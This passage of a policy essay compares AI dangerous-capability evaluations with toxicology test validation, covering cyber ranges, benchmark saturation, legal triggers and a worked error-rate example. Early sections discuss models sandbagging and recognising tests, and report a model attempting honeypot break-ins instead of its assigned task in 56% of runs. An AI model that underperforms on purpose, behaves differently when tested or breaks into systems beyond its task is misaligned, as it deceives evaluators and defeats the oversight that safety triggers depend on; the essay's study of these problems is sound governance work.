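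A model may sandbag, meaning that it performs worse on a test than it could. OpenAI's framework says that testers should then find a way to draw out the model's full ability, or assume a cautious upper limit. A model cannot fake a successful break-in, so the 23 successes on Zero Energy stand whether or not the models knew the network was simulated. A failure, however, could mean that the model lacks the ability, that it held back, or that the testers did not give it enough time or suitable tools. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with a larger budget or different prompting, and it calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Such capability tests should therefore produce few false positives, but their rate of false negatives, the more worrying error for a safety trigger, is unknown.

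The problem is worse for tests of what a model tends to do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up "honeypots", simulated systems that a model could break into instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests with its production safeguards off, and Astra never did. Astra's score suggests that it is better behaved, as do other tests OpenAI reports, but a model that recognised the honeypots would get the same score. Toxicologists usually code their samples so that technicians' expectations don't bias the results, but AI testers also have to keep the model from recognising the test.

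### Tests that stop discriminating

AI models change quickly, so a test that separates good models from better ones may give nearly all of them the same score within months. The rabbit eye test, by contrast, stayed in use for decades because rabbits' eyes did not change.

| Test | Early result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | First completed in April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete it |
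| ExploitBench | – | GPT-6 Astra scored 100% by 1 September 2026 |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt with flaws from June to August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scored 39% | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt | Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, reported on 1 December 2026 |

The second entry for The Last Ones comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and the 39% comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on noze's company blog. Astra's scores of 100% on the older version of the benchmark and 39% on the newer one could mean that it had been exposed to some of the older answers, or that the newer flaws were harder. OpenAI's public account doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

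Zero Energy had the shortest useful life. It took five months to design, build and secure, much less time than any toxicity test took to validate, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his staff had expected it to last much longer. It never produced an intermediate score because one generation of models always failed and the next always succeeded.

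A test that every new model passes can still show that a model has reached a fixed threshold. If solving Zero Energy indicates Critical capability, a developer whose model solves it should apply the Critical safeguards, however many other models have solved it too. But the test can no longer show whether a model has reached the next threshold or how far it has passed this one. Recording measurements, as Jacobs and colleagues recommend for ring trials, helps distinguish between models that pass. Both Astra models scored 100%, but the newer one needed about 40% of the money and 36% of the time.

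Replacing a worn-out test can make scores hard to compare across versions. OpenAI's rebuilt ExploitBench draws only on V8 flaws disclosed in one summer, and each later version would contain new flaws of unknown difficulty. A score of 39% on one version and 50% on the next might reflect a better model or an easier set of flaws. Toxicologists can avoid this problem by testing the same reference chemicals for years. An AI tester could run the old and new versions on several models before switching, but the comparison would be useful only while those models still score differently on the old version.

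## What the toxicology record implies for requiring validated AI tests

The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. If a law had required someone to validate the range first, at least one more generation of models would probably have come out before its results could bind anyone. The general argument runs as follows:

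1. A duty should not depend on a test whose error rates nobody knows.
2. Validating a test on the toxicology model takes from three to more than ten years.
3. AI models, and the tests for them, change within months.
4. A law that requires full validation first would therefore have no working trigger.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, although several authors defend the first premise by comparing AI evaluation with the testing of drugs, medical instruments or nuclear reactors. All three premises are partly right, but they leave out what developers have to do while they wait for a validated test, and the conclusion depends on that too.

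### Duties and unknown error rates

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) compares a benchmark score published without evidence of its reliability to a clinical measurement from an instrument nobody has checked. It treats the missing evidence as a scientific weakness in academic work and as a governance failure when a regulator relies on the score. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), on outside bodies that would check AI developers' safety, cites two precedents. The FDA expects drug companies to show that their analytical procedures suit their purpose, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designers to compare their computer models' predictions with experiments.

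These precedents support the premise less than they seem to. A company can't sell a new drug or run a reactor until the regulator approves it, so a strict validation requirement delays the product. An AI developer can go ahead until a valid test triggers protections, so the same requirement delays those protections.

Toxicologists have not followed the premise consistently either. Regulators relied for decades on animal tests that nobody had formally validated, but few people would say they should have left poisons unlabelled.

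A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. The more burdensome a duty is and the harder it is to reverse, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A rough test may be good enough to justify two weeks of closer study, but not to stop a release for a year. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) takes a similar view. It rejects any universal accuracy threshold and proposes that institutions write a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each important claim, and rely on each claim only as far as the evidence supports it. The paper on verification organizations also does not adopt the strict version, since it would phase in further obligations as methods mature.

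Unvalidated tests also have drawbacks. A false alarm burdens a developer and its customers, and the developer might challenge it in court, as Jacobs and colleagues warn could happen with poorly validated toxicity tests. A false negative can be worse than no result, because engineers who would have added safeguards on suspicion may leave them out after a reassuring score. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the UK institute itself has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

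### How much of the decade would carry over

The second premise is historically accurate. The 11 tests with usable dates took a median of ten years, and the quickest took three. The premise is weaker as a forecast for AI, because much of that time had little to do with laboratory work.

A single national regulator could skip international agreement, which was often the slowest part. American agencies accepted the mouse allergy test 21 months after its developers submitted it to ICCVAM. A one-year trial followed by a review of that length would take under three years, which is much less than a decade, though developers would still release several generations of AI models in that time.

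Committees can be slow in AI policy too. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use in hiring. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act*, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. It covers quality management, so failed experiments can't explain the delay. When it appeared, the Commission still had not requested standards for general-purpose models, which are the models that capability triggers apply to.

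Some of the scientific work would also be harder than in toxicology, because AI testers have no set of models whose danger they already know. A test of hacking or biology capabilities could stall as the embryonic stem cell test did. Scientists endorsed that test, but it probably covered too little to become a guideline.

### What changes, the model or the test

The third premise treats two different kinds of change as the same. Toxicologists validate a test once and then use it for years on chemicals that did not exist when they validated it. A new AI model is like a new chemical in this respect. If a procedure gives consistent results and measures the right ability, a tester can apply it to next year's model without validating it again.

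Medical regulators already work with products that change. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that European and American rules and guidance for AI-enabled medical devices call for evidence throughout the product's life, traceable records and control over changes. Some toxicologists want to treat test methods this way. In *Next generation validation for next generation risk assessment*, Kopańska and Hartung (2026) criticize traditional validation for fixing a protocol at one point in time. They would validate a method for a stated use, record each version, and agree in advance which events should prompt a new review.

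*VITAL* (2026) reviewed the literature on validating AI agents for drug development and found that the most common concern, raised in 87% of sources, was models that drift or keep learning. Drift is a serious problem for a hospital or drug company that relies on an AI system every day, but it matters less for a trigger test because a developer runs the test on one fixed version and can run it again on the next.

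Another reason a frozen protocol causes more trouble in AI is that it includes the software that lets the model use tools and check its own work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hacking benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of a common type of memory flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. A protocol validated with the original software would have given repeatable results that badly understated the model's ability. The validated procedure therefore has to include a rule for how hard testers must try, such as using the best public tools available that month, which makes results from different months harder to compare.

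### Cheap tests and slow ones

AI testers can repeat some tests, including Zero Energy, quickly and cheaply. Three institutes could complete a ring trial on ten models within weeks if developers gave them access. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that developers can't run evaluations constantly. They test at intervals and leave a safety buffer, so that a model should show warning signs some time before it becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the buffer is reliable, because a dangerous ability could appear at the same time as its supposed warning signs.

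Speed helps much more with reliability than with relevance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised laboratory trial, found no significant benefit in completing the core tasks. The trial's later pooled analysis estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The two studies measured different things, but a regulator who had only the quick, computer-based results would probably have been more alarmed than one who had both.

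The slow test took eight weeks of laboratory sessions, which ended in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. Anthropic (2026) describes the same problem with slow tests in explaining why it revised its safety policy. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies could help settle the question, but more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

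So the third premise is mostly wrong about reliability, which testers could establish in months, and mostly right about relevance. A procedure validated against people's real performance in 2025 may still work in 2027, but someone has to check that the score still relates to the harm in the same way.

### What applies in the meantime

When toxicologists were slow to replace an animal test, regulators kept using it. More animals died because of the delay, and a worse test sometimes stayed in use, but corrosive chemicals still got warning labels. The EPA's hormone screening programme had no older test battery to use in the meantime. The 1996 statute required validated tests and set a deadline, but it set no automatic consequence for pesticides if the tests were not ready. Companies kept selling pesticides under the ordinary rules, which caught only some hormone effects.

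An AI law that waits for a validated capability test would create a situation close to the hormone case, because regulators have no older test of hacking or biological ability to fall back on. They do have weaker substitutes, such as the EU's computing threshold, which applies without any capability test, and large developers' own frameworks. But these mostly require a developer to evaluate and manage its own risks, so the protection they give depends heavily on the developer's judgment.

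The default also affects who wants validation to succeed. If no duty applies until someone validates the test, a developer that dislikes the duty gains when trials fail or comments go unresolved. Under a precautionary default, safeguards apply to every model above some size until a valid test clears it, so the same developer has a reason to pay for the trial, share its models and answer comments quickly. Cosmetics companies had a somewhat similar incentive after 1980, when public pressure over rabbit tests led them to fund alternatives.

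Anthropic has already acted this way voluntarily. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards for relevant models, and it says it has taken a precautionary approach when it could not tell whether a model had definitively crossed a threshold. It reports that these safeguards were affordable, but admits that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to do the same.

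A more serious problem with a precautionary default is that it requires a test that can show a model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no evaluation based on observed behaviour can do that, since testers who fail to elicit harmful behaviour may just not have found the right method. If they are right, a temporary precaution would become permanent. That might be acceptable for a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, but much less so for a ban on release. A precautionary default therefore suits duties that developers could tolerate for years.

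European lawmakers considered a compromise for high-risk AI systems. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the Commission proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or equivalent guidance were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The final law dropped the link to standards and kept the two dates. The Commission says this should help ensure that standards are in place before the duties start. If they aren't, the duties will apply anyway, unless lawmakers move the dates again.

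### A worked comparison

Suppose developers finish 20 models in a year and 2 of them are dangerous enough to need special safeguards. A test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. On average it gives:

- dangerous models caught: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6
- dangerous models missed: 2 × 0.2 = 0.4
- false alarms: 18 × 0.2 = 3.6
- harmless models cleared: 18 × 0.8 = 14.4

The test flags 5.2 models on average, and 31% of those flags are correct. It has a 64% chance of catching both dangerous models. Without a trigger, both would be released without protections, though a regulator who saw only the false alarms might call the test a poor one.

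Extending the example to ten years, with 20 new models each year, shows the effects of waiting. Validation produces a test with 95% sensitivity and specificity after one, four or ten years. Until then, the law can omit the trigger, use the 80% test, or require safeguards for every model. The table gives the ten-year totals, with false alarms (harmless models required to have safeguards) rounded to whole numbers.

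| Validation takes | No trigger until then | 80% test until then | Safeguards for all until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.9 missed, 8 false alarms | 1.3 missed, 12 false alarms | 0.9 missed, 26 false alarms |
| 4 years | 8.6 missed, 5 false alarms | 2.2 missed, 20 false alarms | 0.6 missed, 77 false alarms |
| 10 years | 20 missed, no false alarms | 4 missed, 36 false alarms | None missed, 180 false alarms |

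Using the rough test instead of no test prevents 1.6 misses and adds 3.6 false alarms a year. That is worthwhile if a miss does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a false alarm (3.6 ÷ 1.6). Requiring safeguards for every model prevents another 0.4 misses a year but adds another 14.4 false alarms, so it is better than the rough test only if a miss is more than 36 times as harmful. For a catastrophic cyberattack, many people would put the ratio far above 36. For a threshold for more ordinary harm, the ratio might be between 2.25 and 36.

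These ratios don't depend on how long validation takes. A longer wait makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which option is best, provided that using the rough test doesn't delay its replacement. If it does, the best option can change. Suppose regulators grow comfortable with the 80% test and nobody ever validates a better one, much as the old animal tests stayed in use. The ten-year total is then 4 misses and 36 false alarms. A law with no trigger for one year and the better test for the next nine would have fewer of both, with 2.9 misses and 8 false alarms. If the better test took four years to arrive, waiting for it would lead to more misses than using the rough test permanently. The rough test would then be the better choice if a miss were more than about seven times as harmful as a false alarm.

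For simplicity, the example assumes that every model is either dangerous or harmless, that the test's errors are independent, that safeguards always work, and that developers use them only when the law requires it. The last assumption exaggerates the harm of having no trigger, because some developers already add safeguards when they suspect a model is dangerous.

The test's value depends heavily on the share of dangerous models, which is a guess. If 1 model in 100 is dangerous, the same test catches 0.16 dangerous models a year and raises about 4 false alarms. Only 4% of its flags are correct, and a miss has to be about 25 times as harmful as a false alarm for the test to be better than no test.

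Nobody would know the 80% figure in advance, and measuring it would also take a long time with only two dangerous models a year. Even a test that caught every dangerous model would need 17 successes before the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity reached 80% (0.8¹⁷ is just under 2.5%), which would take eight and a half years. Testers could shorten this by deliberately training models to have a dangerous skill, or by using older models with known abilities, but they would then have to show that these resemble the models that developers release.

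### What toxicologists calculated about delay

Toxicologists have made similar comparisons for chemicals. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* (Price, Hubbell and colleagues, 2021) measures a testing method's cost per correct regulatory decision. It adds up the probability of a correct decision in each year after the results arrive, discounting later years by 3% a year, and divides the cost of testing by that total.

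In an example from Price and colleagues, a test costs $5 million, takes ten years and leads to the right decision 90% of the time. Over 20 years it yields a discounted total of 5.88 correct decision-years, at $0.85 million each. By the same calculation, a two-year test with the same cost and accuracy would yield about 12.0, at $0.42 million each. Price and colleagues found that cutting a test's cost or duration to a fifth could matter more than cutting its uncertainty to a fifth. The advantage shrank when regulators had to choose among several levels of control, because those decisions depend on smaller differences in risk.

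The EPA reached a similar result for one of its own methods. Its *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* compared a five-day animal study of gene activity, which supports an assessment in under a year, with the traditional process built on a two-year rodent study. The agency assumed the faster method was less certain but preferred it in most scenarios, because an earlier decision protected people sooner.

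These results favour early use of imperfect tests, but the measure used by Price and colleagues assumes that regulators can make no decision before the test results arrive, so those years count for nothing. Tossing a coin on the first day and following the result for 20 years would score a discounted 7.66 correct decision-years, more than the ten-year test. The measure therefore can't show whether any test is better than a sensible default. It also weights misses and false alarms equally, which would be a poor choice for AI if a miss is much more harmful.

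### Trusting only one kind of result

Toxicologists found several ways to use a test before they fully trusted it. One was to accept only positive results. European regulators first used the mouse allergy test this way, falling back on guinea pig tests when the result was negative.

Barnett and Thiergart's analysis supports the same rule for AI. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, while a model that fails might succeed with better tools. In his 2024 essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Luca Righetti takes the opposite view, that a model that fails is probably safe but one that passes may still not be dangerous.

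They disagree partly because they have different tests in mind. Righetti was writing about biology tests, where answering questions is much easier than making a virus. A model that cannot answer the questions probably can't guide a novice through the work, but a model that answers them correctly might not be able to either. On a cyber range, the model carries out the attack itself, so a success is close to the actual harm. A regulator could reasonably accept positive results from realistic tasks and be more careful with positive results from question sets. Righetti's trust in failures is harder to defend now that models can underperform deliberately. Failures can also mislead without any deception, as the jump from 5% to 71% on the hacking benchmark showed.

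The rule would require a second, slower study for most models, because most test negative. In the worked example, 14.8 of the 20 models would need one, so the quick test would avoid only about a quarter of the slow studies. The mouse test had the same weakness for companies whose products were mostly harmless. The larger problem is that AI has no equivalent of the guinea pig test. Without a trusted second test, "do not accept negatives" either requires a long laboratory trial for every model that tests negative or amounts to a precautionary default.

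### Reliability first, and narrower claims

Some toxicologists would check reliability and relevance separately. For AI tests, reliability takes fewer resources to check, and a trial between institutes could have caught the router mistake on Zero Energy. Such a trial would mainly require staff time and secure access to models without their safeguards, which developers may be reluctant to give to several institutes at once. The paper on verification organizations proposes validation institutions that would run such studies and share materials and protocols.

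The risk is that regulators will trust a test more than they should because it is reliable. A biology question set would probably do very well in a ring trial, since any competent laboratory can mark the answers, yet the laboratory trial suggests that its score is a poor guide to what a novice can do. *Measurement Without Validity* makes the related point that agreement between scorers is secondary if a benchmark doesn't measure what the law is meant to address. A regulator could limit the harm by letting a test that has passed only the reliability stage trigger a further study, but nothing more burdensome.

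Narrowing the claim worked well for eye irritation, where regulators first accepted tests only for severe damage. An AI regulator could likewise ask whether a model can take over a particular type of undefended network from a foothold inside, within a fixed budget, rather than whether the model has "Critical" cyber capability in general. If it can, the regulator could impose a specific duty, such as tighter control over who can use the model for hacking.

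Evidence for a narrow claim like this is much easier to collect, but the law would need many such claims to cover the same risks, and could still miss a dangerous ability that none of them covered. Testers also can't just add the narrow results together. *VITAL* reports that AI agents which perform well individually can be unreliable in combination. Conversely, a model might fall short on every test and still do harm by combining partial skills. Toxicologists took 13 years to begin filling the gap in the middle of the eye irritation scale, and a developer could exploit a gap in AI tests that lasted as long.

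### Reference models for successor tests

AI tests stop being useful quickly, so performance standards might be the most useful practice to borrow from toxicology. Once reference chemicals were established, the EpiDerm skin model needed only about a quarter as many blind runs as EPISKIN. An AI regulator could similarly keep a set of archived models with agreed results. A new cyber range would have to distinguish the capable models from the others before it could replace an old range, and this check might take weeks.

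The regulator would have to persuade developers to keep old model versions available, or rely on models with published weights, which anyone can run. The strongest models are usually closed, so a set of only open models would leave out the most informative cases.

This design fails at the frontier, where regulators most need it. If every existing model fails a new range, testers have no positive example to check it against. They could ask skilled human hackers to attempt it, which would at least show whether a capable attacker can succeed. A standard that requires agreement with the old test would also preserve the old test's mistakes, as happened when toxicologists judged new eye tests against results from rabbits. It would be safer to compare the new test with everything testers have since learned about the reference models, including how people have misused them.

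### Provisional use with an expiry date

The mouse allergy test was in provisional use for about ten years under a rule that set no end date. A law on AI tests could set one, for example by letting an unvalidated test trigger duties for only 18 months unless the regulator reviews the evidence and renews it. The regulator could also review the test earlier if every new model passes or if testers find a much better way to draw out a model's abilities. Kopańska and Hartung's agreed triggers for re-review would serve this purpose.

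A cautious regulator might start with a trial period in which the result has no legal force. *AI snake oil?*, a paper on AI in toxicology, recommends "shadow-mode" pilots for new ways of validating AI methods, in which the new procedure runs alongside the existing one without replacing it. A year-long trial of an AI trigger test would show how often laboratories agree and how many models the test would have flagged. In the worked example, it would also let two dangerous models through unless a precautionary duty applied in the meantime. The trial would provide little evidence of the test's sensitivity unless someone later found out which models had been dangerous.

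Under provisional use, the developer faces some false alarms, about 3.6 a year in the example, and the regulator has to review the test every 18 months. What happens when the provisional period expires matters more than its exact length. If the duty lapses with the test, a developer that dislikes it can just wait for it to expire. If every large model must have safeguards instead, false alarms rise to 18 a year. That gives developers a strong reason to help finish the validation, but it also puts pressure on the regulator to renew a bad test so that the broader requirement doesn't take effect.

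Deadlines are also easy to move. The EPA repeatedly postponed its hormone tests by a few months, and European lawmakers delayed the high-risk AI duties partly because the standards were late. An expiry date is more likely to hold if the law specifies that a precautionary rule will replace the test unless the regulator publishes its reasons for choosing something weaker.
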